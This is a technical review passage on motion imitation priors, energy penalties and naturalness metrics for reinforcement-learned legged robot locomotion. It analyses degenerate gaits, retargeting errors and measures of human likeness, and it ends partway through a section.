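# Motion imitation priors and naturalness regularizers against degenerate locomotion

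## Why a reward for moving forward produces bad gaits

Motion priors and naturalness regularizers shape how a simulated body moves while it learns a task, usually walking or running at a given speed. A motion prior is a model, learned from recorded movement, that scores or constrains how natural a motion is. A regularizer is a term that favors some behaviors whatever the task, such as a penalty on energy use. Animators use both to make characters move like people or animals, and roboticists use them to get walking controllers that work on real machines. Both groups train by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one and adjusts itself to raise the total. When that score measures forward speed and little else, training often produces a gait the designer would reject.

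### Reinforcement learning on a simulated body

Learning runs in short time steps. At each step the controller receives the *state* of the body, meaning its joint angles, velocities and orientation, or whatever part of these its sensors can measure. It picks an *action*, the body moves, and a reward function turns the result into a single number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the learned function from state to action, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode:

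J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. This objective depends on the task only through the rewards. Two policies with the same expected return are equally good under it.

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with two simulated humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The policy receives joint angles and velocities, its previous action, readings from a motion sensor in the body and the commanded velocity. It outputs one number for each of the twelve leg joints, fifty times a second.

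Those numbers are target angles. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint turns the target into a torque, as a damped spring would:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint velocity

The gain k_p sets the stiffness of the spring and k_d sets the damping. These gains affect what a policy can learn. With k_p = 60 and k_d = 3, Bohlinger and Peters had both robots, the G1 and the T1, walking after about 13 minutes of simulated experience. With softer default gains, the G1 needed 22 minutes and the T1 66.

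Between actions, the joint targets stay fixed while the simulator advances the physics in smaller time steps. A typical setting is four steps of 0.005 seconds per action, which *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses for three of its four robots. At each step, the simulator approximates where the body touches the ground and how hard the ground pushes back.

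Most researchers accept the approximation because training on a physical robot is slow and damages the hardware. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) puts the usual requirement at tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous running on a physical robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel and collected about 4.2 years of experience in 16 hours on one GPU.

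The finished policy then has to work on a real robot, where the physics differs from the simulation in ways that affect gait. Bao and colleagues note that simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, while real motors saturate and lag. Friction and ground stiffness are also partly guesswork. A common defense is *domain randomization*, in which the designer varies such quantities during training so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value. Escontrela and colleagues sampled the friction coefficient between 0.35 and 1.65, changed the robot's mass by up to a kilogram either way, and gave it random shoves. *ECO* (2026), a study of energy-constrained humanoid walking, reports that policies can also behave differently on the real robot unless the PD gains make its joints follow their targets as they did in simulation. A gait built on rapid, violent motor commands is likely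 to transfer poorly because it depends on the parts of the physics that simulators model least accurately.

### Three kinds of degenerate gait

A *degenerate gait* is one that scores well on the reward but that the designer would reject on sight or could not run on a real robot. The term covers three situations with different causes.

Some gaits exploit an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes soft simulated robots evolved by an algorithm that breeds the highest-scoring designs. To save computation, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The physics engine pushed them back out, which gave the robots extra energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers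 had to add damping at the ground, raise the minimum body size and change the time-step rule.

Contact errors of this sort still occur. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can in a current robot benchmark whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second in one physics step, with no part of the robot touching it. The engine had suddenly registered the can as lying inside the wall of a basket. No policy was exploiting the fault, but if such a jump increased the reward, optimization could favor policies that trigger it.

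Other gaits exploit a gap in the reward, and they can appear even when the physics is entirely correct. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reports the same problem on a physical four-legged robot, where better simulation could not have prevented it. The reward measured forward velocity in the robot's own frame of reference, and the robot learned to dive. As the body pitches down, its "forward" axis tilts toward the floor, so a fall onto the head registers as high forward speed. Projecting the velocity onto the ground plane fixed this.

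A gait can also work but look unnatural. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) observed that simulated characters could get from one point to another without falling and still look nothing like a real runner. Their movements were jerky and used far more energy than an animal's would, and they moved lopsidedly even though their bodies were perfectly symmetric. Such a gait would be a failure in an animated film, but it might be tolerable in a warehouse robot if the motors can withstand it.

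*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates flawed rewards from weaknesses in the training environment, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In one of its cases, researchers used an algorithm that searched for a wide variety of gaits in a simulated humanoid, and removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the environment, though one could equally say that the task never specified staying upright.

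The classification matters in practice because penalties and motion priors do not fix the simulator. They can keep an exploit from increasing the total reward, but the contact force remains faulty, and a policy could still learn to exploit it with more natural-looking motion.

### Two gaits at one speed

The quadruped that Escontrela and colleagues trained shows how a speed reward ranks a vibration against a walk. Their *task reward*, the part of the reward that sets what to achieve, pays for matching a commanded velocity. For forward speed it has the form

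reward = exp(−|commanded speed − actual speed|)

which equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks as the error grows. One policy trained on the task reward alone and learned to move by vibrating its feet against the ground. Another trained with an additional *style reward*, a part of the reward that covers how to move, in this case learned from recordings of a dog. The table gives their results at a command of 0.4 meters per second. Its middle row puts the average speeds into the formula above, and cost of transport is power divided by weight times speed.

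| | Task reward only | Task and style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Speed reward at that average | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Cost of transport | 14.03 | 1.07 |

The vibrating policy uses about thirteen times as much energy per unit of weight and distance but scores slightly higher. It also tracks the command more closely at the other three speeds compared, up to 1.6 meters per second.

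The reward depends on the trunk's velocity, and many patterns of leg movement produce the same trunk velocity and so receive the same reward. Which pattern training settles on depends on how easy each is to find and on tiny differences in tracking, neither of which favors walking. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole in a measure is often easier for a search to reach than the behavior the measure stands for. Tracking may even count against walking. A walking body speeds up and slows down within every stride, as Bohlinger and Peters point out, and a reward for holding one speed at every instant slightly penalizes that variation. Many small, rapid contacts could plausibly hold the trunk steadier.

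The walking policy was also earning reward for style and may have given up some accuracy for it, so the comparison does not rule out a natural walk that holds exactly 0.4 meters per second. It does show that, of these two gaits, the task reward is higher for the wrong one. This gap between the reward as written and what the designer wants is called *reward misspecification*, and it is familiar in this field. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, called the rewards in standard locomotion benchmarks "highly underspecified" and described the usual response, which is to train, look at the gait, adjust the reward and train again.

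### Motion capture and retargeting

The reward leaves out naturalness, which is hard to write down because it has no agreed formula. Examples of natural movement are plentiful, though, and motion capture turns them into data. *RoboMoCap* (Deshmukh, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical optical system. The performer wears a suit with 53 reflective markers, and infrared cameras around the room record each marker's 3D position 120 times a second. Software then fits a jointed model of the human body to the markers, producing a sequence of poses. In the paper's recordings, the fitted body typically lies within about five millimeters of the measured markers.

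Motion datasets range from a few seconds to hundreds of hours. RoboMoCap has more than 200 hours from 14 people, and another recent collection, BONES-SEED, has 288 hours from 522 people. LAFAN1, which robotics researchers use heavily, has 4.6 hours. The dog recordings used for the quadruped above total 4.5 seconds.

A robot cannot simply replay a person's joint angles. Its limbs have different lengths, its joints have different ranges and its weight sits in different places. *Retargeting* converts a motion recorded on one body into poses for another, and the result can serve as a *reference motion* for a policy to imitate. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, set out a representative procedure:

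1. The user pairs each main part of the human body with a part of the robot.
2. The software rotates the human parts so that the two bodies agree in a resting pose.
3. It scales the human positions to the robot's size, with separate factors for different parts of the body.
4. It solves for the joint angles that bring the robot's parts closest to those scaled positions and orientations, within the joint limits. This calculation is known as inverse kinematics.
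5. It repeats the calculation for every frame, starting each time from the previous answer.

These steps don't account for masses or forces, so the output can be physically impossible. Feet can sink through the floor or slide when they should be planted, and legs can pass through each other. Araújo and colleagues measured how such faults affect policies. They retargeted two dances of about two minutes each with an older method called PHC, which in one case put the robot 60 centimeters into the ground. In the simulator used for training, policies that imitated those versions never completed the dance, while policies trained on three other versions completed it at least 99 percent of the time.

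Their own method did worse on other data. When Deshmukh and colleagues used it to retarget about 18 hours of their recordings to the G1, the robot penetrated the ground in 72.5 percent of frames, compared with 20.9 percent for PHC and none for OmniRetarget, which was built to preserve contacts. A reference motion is therefore an estimate of how a person would move in the robot's body, and the conversion adds errors that weren't in the person's motion.

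### Where a constraint can enter

Designers most often put constraints in the reward, by adding weighted style terms to the task term. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used as a baseline has 13 style terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration and hard footfalls, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) puts the usual number for humanoids at 20 or more. A policy can still learn a penalized behavior if that behavior gains more reward from other terms than it loses to the penalty.

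A constraint can instead be put in the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimizes. Yu and colleagues used a mirror-symmetry loss, which penalizes a policy for not giving mirrored actions in mirrored states. They avoided a symmetry reward because a gait's symmetry can only be judged over a stretch of movement, so the reward would arrive late and rarely. A loss on the actions gives a signal at every state in the training batch.

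Another option is to restrict movement through the policy's structure. One network learns from motion clips to turn a compact code into joint commands, and a second network learns the task by choosing codes. This narrows the range of movement, but *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) cautions that the second network can still choose codes that produce unnatural motion.

Limiting the action space is a blunter method. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, wanted a quadruped to trot but did not see how to achieve this by adjusting the reward. They supplied a fixed trotting rhythm and let the policy add corrections of at most 0.25 radians to the leg commands, a limit that held regardless of the reward. With the rhythm alone, the real robot lost its balance and sat down. With the learned corrections, the simulated robot trotted stably.

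Finally, a constraint can come from the data. Bohlinger and Peters gave each recorded step of experience a 50% chance of being replaced by its left-right mirror image, so the policy learned about both sides of the gait from either one. Without the mirroring, the G1 took 21 minutes to learn to walk instead of 13. A style reward learned from motion clips acts through both the data and the reward, because the choice of clips determines what counts as natural and a weight determines how much that matters.

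We can judge a remedy in any of these places by whether it removes degenerate gaits, how much it reduces task performance, and what the designer must now specify instead. The last is easy to overlook. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a new kind of legged robot to roll. When the reward for heading toward the goal dominated, the robot learned a twisting, frog-like hop. When the reward for spin dominated, it rocked in place. It rolled properly only after the researchers locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, which turned the legs into a wheel. This removed the bad gaits, but the designers had to specify the wheel shape themselves.

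## How the naturalness of a gait is measured

A gait can be natural in at least three senses. It can resemble the way people or animals move, suit the robot's mechanics, or look right to a viewer. Researchers use "natural" for all of these, and the metrics they report as evidence of naturalness often give conflicting results.

### Measures that need only the motion

*Cost of transport* (CoT), the measure that exposed the vibrating quadruped, has the formula

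CoT = P / (m × g × v)

Here P is average power, m is mass, g is gravitational acceleration and v is speed. The units cancel, so researchers can compare bodies of different sizes, but the result depends on what they count as power. Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, add the heat lost in the motor windings to the mechanical power, which is torque times joint velocity. Without the heat term, a robot holding a deep crouch would appear to use no power, because a joint that isn't moving does no mechanical work. CoT measures only efficiency, and a stiff shuffle can have a low CoT.

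The *Symmetry Index* compares one quantity on the two sides of the body, such as the peak bend of each knee:

SI = 2|L − R| / (L + R)

The symmetry index is the difference between the left and right peak joint angles divided by their mean. If the left knee bends 60 degrees and the right 50, the index is 0.18. Zero means the peaks are equal, and 2 means that one side doesn't move. A zero is weak evidence of a good gait, since a two-footed hop also scores zero, as does a vibration that both legs share equally or a gait in which one leg reaches its peak at the wrong moment. The index is also unstable when both peaks are small, because a difference of a degree or two then produces a large value.

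Smoothness measures usually rely on acceleration or on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bionic Human-Motion Style Transfer for Physically Executable Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robots*, estimate both from joint positions q in successive frames:

acceleration: |q(t) − 2q(t−1) + q(t−2)|

jerk: |q(t) − 3q(t−1) + 3q(t−2) − q(t−3)|

The formulas sum these values over the joints and average them over time. They don't divide by the time between frames, so results at different frame rates aren't comparable. A robot that stands still gets a perfect score.

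Simulator settings can also change a smoothness score. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) retrained a simulated humanoid with a coarser physics step, without changing the number of control decisions per second, and measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. They think the finer steps had been averaging out brief spikes at each ground contact. Their method for reducing joint acceleration also led the policy to concentrate its movement in a few joints and hold the rest nearly still, which is smoother by the formula but isn't how people walk.

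Foot sliding is the most specific of these measures. A foot that bears weight should stay where it is, so Huang and colleagues add up how far each foot moves horizontally while in contact with the ground, divide by the number of contact frames and average the two feet. Contact is hard to determine. They count a foot as in contact if it is less than 5 centimeters above the ground and has moved less than 2 centimeters since the previous frame. At 30 frames per second, this rule excludes any foot that skids faster than 0.6 meters per second, so the score omits the worst slides.

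### Measures that compare a gait with recordings

*Pose error* is the average difference between the robot's joint angles and those in a recording:

error = average over frames t and joints j of |q_j(t) − q̂_j(w(t))|

The hat marks the recording, and w(t) is the recorded frame that the researcher compares with the robot's frame t. If the policy must follow the recording in real time, w(t) is t. If the policy chooses its own tempo, the researcher has to align the two motions first, because otherwise a perfect copy half a step late would score badly. One method rescales time within each stride to run from 0 to 100 percent. Another, *dynamic time warping*, searches for the in-order matching of frames that gives the smallest total error, but it can hide real timing faults, such as a hesitation mid-step.

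A different approach compares the shape of two curves. The *Pearson correlation* between a person's joint curve h and a robot's curve x is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(x − x̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(x − x̄)² )

where a bar marks the average over the stride. Suppose a person's knee bends 5, 20, 60, 20 and 5 degrees at five points in the stride, and the robot's knee bends exactly half as far. The averages are 22 and 11, so each of the robot's deviations from its average is half the person's. The top of the fraction comes to 1,015. The bottom is √(2,030 × 507.5), which is also 1,015. The correlation is 1, a perfect score, though the robot's knee reaches 30 degrees when it should reach 60. Adding 20 degrees to every robot value, which would put the robot in a permanent crouch, leaves the correlation at 1.

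*Fréchet distance* compares whole collections of motions. A neural network turns each clip into a list of features, and the researcher computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each collection. The squared distance is

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the typical motion differs, and the second when the amount or pattern of variety differs. It depends on which features the network extracts, and *NextMotionQA* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand human motion, notes that such distances correlate only weakly with human perception.

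A small Fréchet distance doesn't mean a robot can perform the motion. Huang and colleagues compared methods that restyle a motion, for example by giving a plain walk a slower rhythm and more sway, and had a simulated G1 track the results. The method with the best distance, 34.8, succeeded in 59.8 percent of runs. Their own method had a distance of 39.8 and succeeded in 96.0 percent. Its advantage may be partly due to the tracking policy, which had trained on motions from that method. But a third method, with by far the worst distance at 113.3, also had a higher success rate than the method with the best distance, at 67.1 percent.

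### A Unitree G1 compared with 22 people

The Gait Divergence Analysis Framework (GDAF) combines several of these measures. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare a G1 with 22 able-bodied adults at 28 evenly spaced speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 meters per second. The human data came from an open database of treadmill walking. The robot walked on level ground under Unitree's own controller, which the company trained with reinforcement learning and imitation.

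Feng and colleagues cut both sets of data into strides, rescaled each stride to 0 to 100 percent and averaged the strides at each speed. They divided torque and power by body mass. The framework then computes four quantities:

- **Waveform similarity, R.** This is a weighted average of Pearson correlations across the joints, with a weight of 0.5 on angles, 0.3 on torques and 0.2 on power. Angles get the most weight because they are the most repeatable.
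- **Angle asymmetry, SI.** This variant of the Symmetry Index adds the left-right differences in each joint's maximum and minimum angle. It divides by the human values for both the robot and the people, which puts them on one scale.
- **Work asymmetry, A.** Work is joint power added up over the stride, separately for the moments when a joint supplies energy and when it absorbs it. A is the left-right difference, again relative to the human values.
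- **Work divergence, D.** This is the difference between the robot's work and the human work at each joint, divided by the human work.

The overall score simplifies to

GDAF cost = ¼ × [ SI + A/10 + (1 − R) + D/10 ]

and lower is better. The table gives the results at five speeds, with human values in parentheses.

| Speed (m/s) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle asymmetry, SI | 0.83 (0.81) | 0.85 (0.73) | 0.83 (0.63) | 0.75 (0.55) | 0.68 (0.49) |
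| Work asymmetry, A | 3.37 (0.31) | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.99 (0.14) | 0.65 (0.19) | 0.25 (0.14) |
| Waveform similarity, R | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Work divergence, D | 3.08 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GDAF cost | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The G1 walks more like a person as it speeds up, so testing it only at medium or fast speeds would make its gait look more natural than it is overall. The two asymmetry measures are worst at different speeds. At 0.5 meters per second, its joint angles are almost as symmetric as a person's, so a video might show little wrong, but its mechanical work is more than ten times as asymmetric.

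The robot's hips and knees moved most like a human's, with angle correlations typically above 0.8. Agreement was poorer toward the foot, especially at the subtalar joint, which tilts the foot from side to side. At low speeds the ankle curve lacked the peak that human ankles show. The robot's knees supplied much more energy than human knees at every speed, while its ankles supplied much less and barely pushed off. Its hips supplied less than human hips at higher speeds, so they didn't make up for the weak ankles.

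This division of work may suit the G1. A person's ankle tendons store energy and release it at push-off, while a robot with rigid motors has to produce that burst actively. Feng and colleagues suggest that relying on the knees may keep the robot stable without high peak power at the ankle. The GDAF cost still penalizes this reliance, because it measures likeness to people and has no term for the robot's energy use.

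The weights are a matter of choice. Dividing the work terms by ten, for instance, keeps them from outweighing the others. Without that division, the score still falls with each increase in speed in the table, but the slowest walk is four times as bad as the fastest instead of 1.7 times. Human walking also has a nonzero score that varies with speed. The same formula gives 0.21 for people at 0.5 meters per second and 0.13 at 1.5, so more than a third of the robot's apparent improvement with speed also occurs in people.

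The human asymmetry values are suspiciously high. Feng and colleagues report that people's hip flexion and knees scored close to zero. For the average over six joint pairs to reach 0.81, the other four pairs would have to average about 1.2 out of a possible 2, and healthy young adults aren't that asymmetric. Very small joint angles could inflate the index. Sign conventions could also inflate it. If swinging a leg outward counts as positive on the left and negative on the right, a perfectly mirrored movement registers as asymmetric. The comparison between the robot and people is probably more reliable than either number alone.

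The set-up has other limits. The people walked on a treadmill because they can't hold an exact speed on the ground, but the G1 walked on the ground because it drifted sideways too much to use a treadmill safely. People walk somewhat differently on treadmills than on the ground. The robot's torques were estimates, and it had no foot sensors, so the researchers inferred each heel strike from a sudden change in ankle angle. The G1 is also much shorter than the people, who averaged 1.70 meters, so the same speed is a relatively faster walk for it. The study covers only one controller, which is proprietary. Outsiders can't retrain it with a different reward, so the results don't separate the effects of training from those of the hardware.

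### Ratings by people

Hafner and colleagues measured naturalness by showing 49 online raters videos of a simulated robot about the size of a toy poodle. The robot's jointed spine either moved in one of four ways or stayed locked. Each video showed three versions side by side, and raters chose the most natural, the least natural and the one they would most like to interact with.

The researchers expected the spine motion based on real dogs to rank first, but it came last of the five. A motion they had tuned by optimization came first, and the locked spine came third. They explain that the dog data came from beagles, whose size and weight distribution differ from the robot's, so a movement that was natural for the animal looked wrong on the robot. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers had picked the optimized motion partly by eye from several good candidates, while they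 set the dog-based one by hand without optimizing it.

Hafner and colleagues also expected people to prefer efficient gaits. The locked spine was the most efficient, with the lowest cost of transport at every speed, but it was clearly not the most natural. Among the four moving spines, the order of naturalness matched the order of efficiency exactly for turning and closely for trotting, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but for walking the rank correlation was zero. With only four items to rank, this is weak evidence that viewers favor efficiency, and Hafner and colleagues say the trend may not be strong.

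The raters' answers for "most natural" and "most like to interact with" matched in 97.7 percent of cases. People may like natural movement, or the raters may have treated the two questions as one, so this kind of survey can't separate what is natural from what is pleasing.

Expert raters can apply stricter criteria. In *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared clips of up to five seconds in which two policies tracked the same recorded motion. The table shows how often each measure favored the clip the rater preferred, where chance would be 50 percent.

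| Measure | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| HumanScore (learned from ratings) | 91% |
| Position error of body points | 84% |
| Joint-angle error | 80% |
| Foot-contact accuracy | 79% |
| Jerk | 72% |
| Joint acceleration | 69% |

HumanScore is a network that assigns each clip a number r. Training adjusts the network so that the probability of a rater preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

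Part of its lead comes from having learned from the same six people's judgments of the same four policies, though on different motions. The raters also checked criteria in a fixed order: first falls and loss of balance, then jitter, foot sliding and consistent locomotion, and only then naturalness of the whole body. The 91 percent therefore measures agreement with people following that procedure, and a casual viewer might judge the motions differently.

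A policy with lower pose error can still have a lower HumanScore. On motions that involve objects or surroundings, the policy TWIST2 had a smaller joint-angle error than the policy SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians), but SONIC's HumanScore was nearly twice as high (54.6 against 28.3). A foot that lands at the wrong moment adds little to an error averaged over joints and frames, but viewers notice it at once.

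Naturalness ratings can also change with familiarity. In the pilot study *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), a robot guided participants as they walked. Participants rated the third trial as more natural than the first, but their naturalness rankings didn't differ significantly between gait patterns.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can rate far more videos than a panel of people could. Researchers typically give it frames sampled from each video and a written scale. *TEXEDO* (2026), a system that generates humanoid motion from text, averages eight ratings from two models, using two sets of instructions and either 8 or 16 frames. Those ratings measure how well the motion matches the text, so a stiff or jerky motion could still score well.

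There is some evidence that the models rank methods as people do. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's naturalness ratings with those of 20 people for robot videos from three video generators. Both put the generators in the same order, though with only three generators this would happen by chance one time in six. People's average scores ranged from 4.16 to 6.24, while the model's ranged only from 6.48 to 6.68 and barely separated a generator that visibly melted the robot's body from two that mostly kept it intact.

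Fu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used four models to score how a simulated humanoid's gait looked. All four gave higher scores to jerkier clips, with an average correlation of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat large, energetic movements as signs of confidence and small, smooth ones as signs of stiffness. The clips came from just two policies, one jerkier than the other, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difference between them. The models' overall scores for individual clips showed essentially no agreement with one another.

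A second test by Fu and colleagues suggests that GPT-4o is more likely insensitive to jerk than biased toward it. They trained a policy to keep its torso upright and swing its arms symmetrically, with no control over jerk in the legs. Its joint acceleration was nearly five times that of their smoother policy, yet GPT-4o gave the two almost the same average score (5.01 and 4.92). Newer models may do better, but a few still frames contain little direct information about acceleration, which a simulator can provide exactly.

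In *ROOT* (2026), a system that searches for rewards to produce a requested behavior, three models rate posture and limb coordination using simulator data and videos taken from the left, the right and above. The researchers consider these ratings alongside physical measurements, because a movement can look plausible even when the feet touch the ground in the wrong pattern.

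## Penalties on energy use and jerky control

A gait like the vibrating quadruped's wastes energy, so the most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for energy use from the task reward. When two gaits hold the commanded speed equally well, the one that uses less energy then scores higher. Related penalties discourage control commands that jump from one time step to the next. Neither kind of penalty needs recordings of natural movement, but both can lead the robot to stand still, since that uses the least energy and requires the smoothest commands.

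### What an energy penalty charges for

Most energy penalties use mechanical power, the torque at a joint times its velocity. When a joint brakes, its torque opposes its motion and the product is negative. Penalties differ in how they count this negative power. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adds up the signed products, so braking at one joint offsets work at another. In a steady gait on level ground, the body ends each stride with the energy it began with, so the signed total equals the energy lost to impacts, slipping and friction. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds up absolute values, because the motors don't recharge the battery when they brake. This also penalizes stopping a leg at the end of its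 swing.

Neither version covers the heat a motor produces while holding a joint still, but a penalty on squared torque roughly tracks it. Simulated muscles need a different measure. *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the cube of each muscle's activity, which ranges from 0 to 1. Cubing favors sharing the load, since one muscle at 0.8 adds 0.512 to the penalty, while two at 0.4 add 0.128 in total.

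### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

The idea that such a penalty might produce familiar gaits comes from biomechanics. In 1981 Hoyt and Taylor used energy to explain why horses change gait as they speed up. Each gait is the cheapest over some range of speeds, so an animal saves energy by switching where the cost curves cross. Fu and colleagues asked whether a robot would find the same gaits if its reward charged for energy and left out any description of how the feet should move. For a target speed v*, their reward is

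reward = 20v* − 20|v_x − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 × Σ τ_j q̇_j

Here v_x and v_y are forward and sideways speed, ω is the turning rate, and τ_j and q̇_j are the torque and velocity of joint j. The first term is a survival bonus that the robot receives at every step until the episode ends.

Each of three speeds had its own policy, trained on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. The table compares the results with those of a conventional controller that plans contact forces for a footfall pattern fixed in advance.

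| Target speed (m/s) | Gait that emerged | Energy per meter (J) | Conventional controller, same type of gait (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal pairs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, all four feet together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The footfall patterns were the same on the real robot. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which is inefficient and could burn out real motors. They changed only that term, so this is good evidence that the penalty prevented the tapping.

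The penalty was one of several safeguards. Even with it, all ten runs trained on perfectly flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only with training on slightly bumpy terrain. The set-up also kept joint targets within 0.15 or 0.4 radians of a standing pose, depending on the joint, and ended the episode if the trunk pitched by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Those limits exclude many degenerate gaits regardless of the reward.

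The robot's gaits also match those of animals least closely at high speed. It galloped for a few seconds and then settled into the bounce, which Fu and colleagues group with galloping. Liang and colleagues, who worked with the similar Unitree Go1, treated bouncing as a failure. Their robot bounced at every speed without an energy term, and with one it trotted at high speed, with moments when all four feet were in the air. Evidently, an energy penalty can produce different gaits depending on the robot, the exact formula and where the search settles.

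Two gaits with similar joint movements can lose different amounts of energy at each footfall. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) add a reward based on how well the robot's body passively softens impacts. They report efficiency gains of up to 32 percent, measured by cost of transport, with both hand-written style terms and a style reward learned from animal motion.

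### When standing still wins

Suppose the reward combines the speed term from earlier with a penalty on power P:

reward = exp(−|v* − v|) − cP

At a command of 1 m/s, a motionless robot uses almost no power and earns a reward of exp(−1), or 0.37. A robot that walks at exactly the commanded speed earns 1 − cP, where P is its power use and c is the penalty weight. Once cP exceeds 0.63, standing still earns more than walking at the commanded speed, and better training only makes the robot more likely to learn to stand still.

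The margin is smaller at lower commands. At 0.4 m/s, standing gets a reward of 0.67, so the penalty on a perfect walk has to stay below 0.33. The margin also depends on the shape of the speed term. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses exp(−(v* − v)²/0.25), which gives standing only 0.02 at a command of 1 m/s but 0.85 at 0.2 m/s, where the penalty on a perfect walk has to stay below 0.15. This formula is also flat at its peak, so any penalty that grows with speed makes it slightly better to walk slower than commanded.

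The survival bonus in Fu and colleagues' reward keeps the margin between walking and standing still in proportion to the target speed, v*. When the robot stands still, the bonus of 20v* exactly cancels the speed error, for a total reward of zero. A perfect walk scores 20v* − 0.04P, where P is power, which stays positive as long as the robot uses less than 500 joules per meter. The robot's gaits used 31 to 91. Even so, it learned to stand still, at around the 500th of 15,000 training rounds, before it began to walk. Early in training, a clumsy attempt at walking can score worse than standing still, even when a good walk would score far better.

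Liang and colleagues replace the penalty with a bounded reward that depends on energy per distance:

energy reward = exp( −power / (1000|v_x| + 500|ω|) )

They multiply the energy reward, which lies between 0 and 1, by a weight α. If a motionless robot gets the full energy reward, it earns α, while a perfect straight walk that uses E joules per meter earns 1 + α × exp(−E/1000). With α = 1, the walk always earns more, because standing still gains less than 1 in energy reward and loses the speed reward of 1. With α = 1.5, standing earns more once E exceeds about 1,100. This calculation leaves out their safety terms, and their energy formula is undefined for a completely still robot, but the result fits their tests. A weight of 1 worked throughout, while at 1.5 the robot stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s.

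An energy reward weight that is safe for one robot may not be safe for another. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a test of the same kind of reward on the AlienGo, a larger quadruped than the Go1. At a weight of 0.5, half of what the Go1 tolerated, the policy cut joint effort so far that the robot sank into a crouch and couldn't support itself. To avoid this, the study applies the energy objective only to a high-level policy that picks gait parameters, and leaves balance to a separate low-level policy.

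Dividing the energy term by distance also affects which gaits appear. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and they had to train it partly by copying the three single-speed policies. Using an energy reward per distance, Liang and colleagues got a policy that changed gait by itself from a single training run. It walked one foot at a time up to about 0.4 m/s, then moved its legs in diagonal pairs, and above about 1.7 m/s all four feet left the ground between steps. Kordos and colleagues penalize power without dividing by distance, and they name this as a possible reason their robot trots at every speed.

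### Raising the weight as the robot improves

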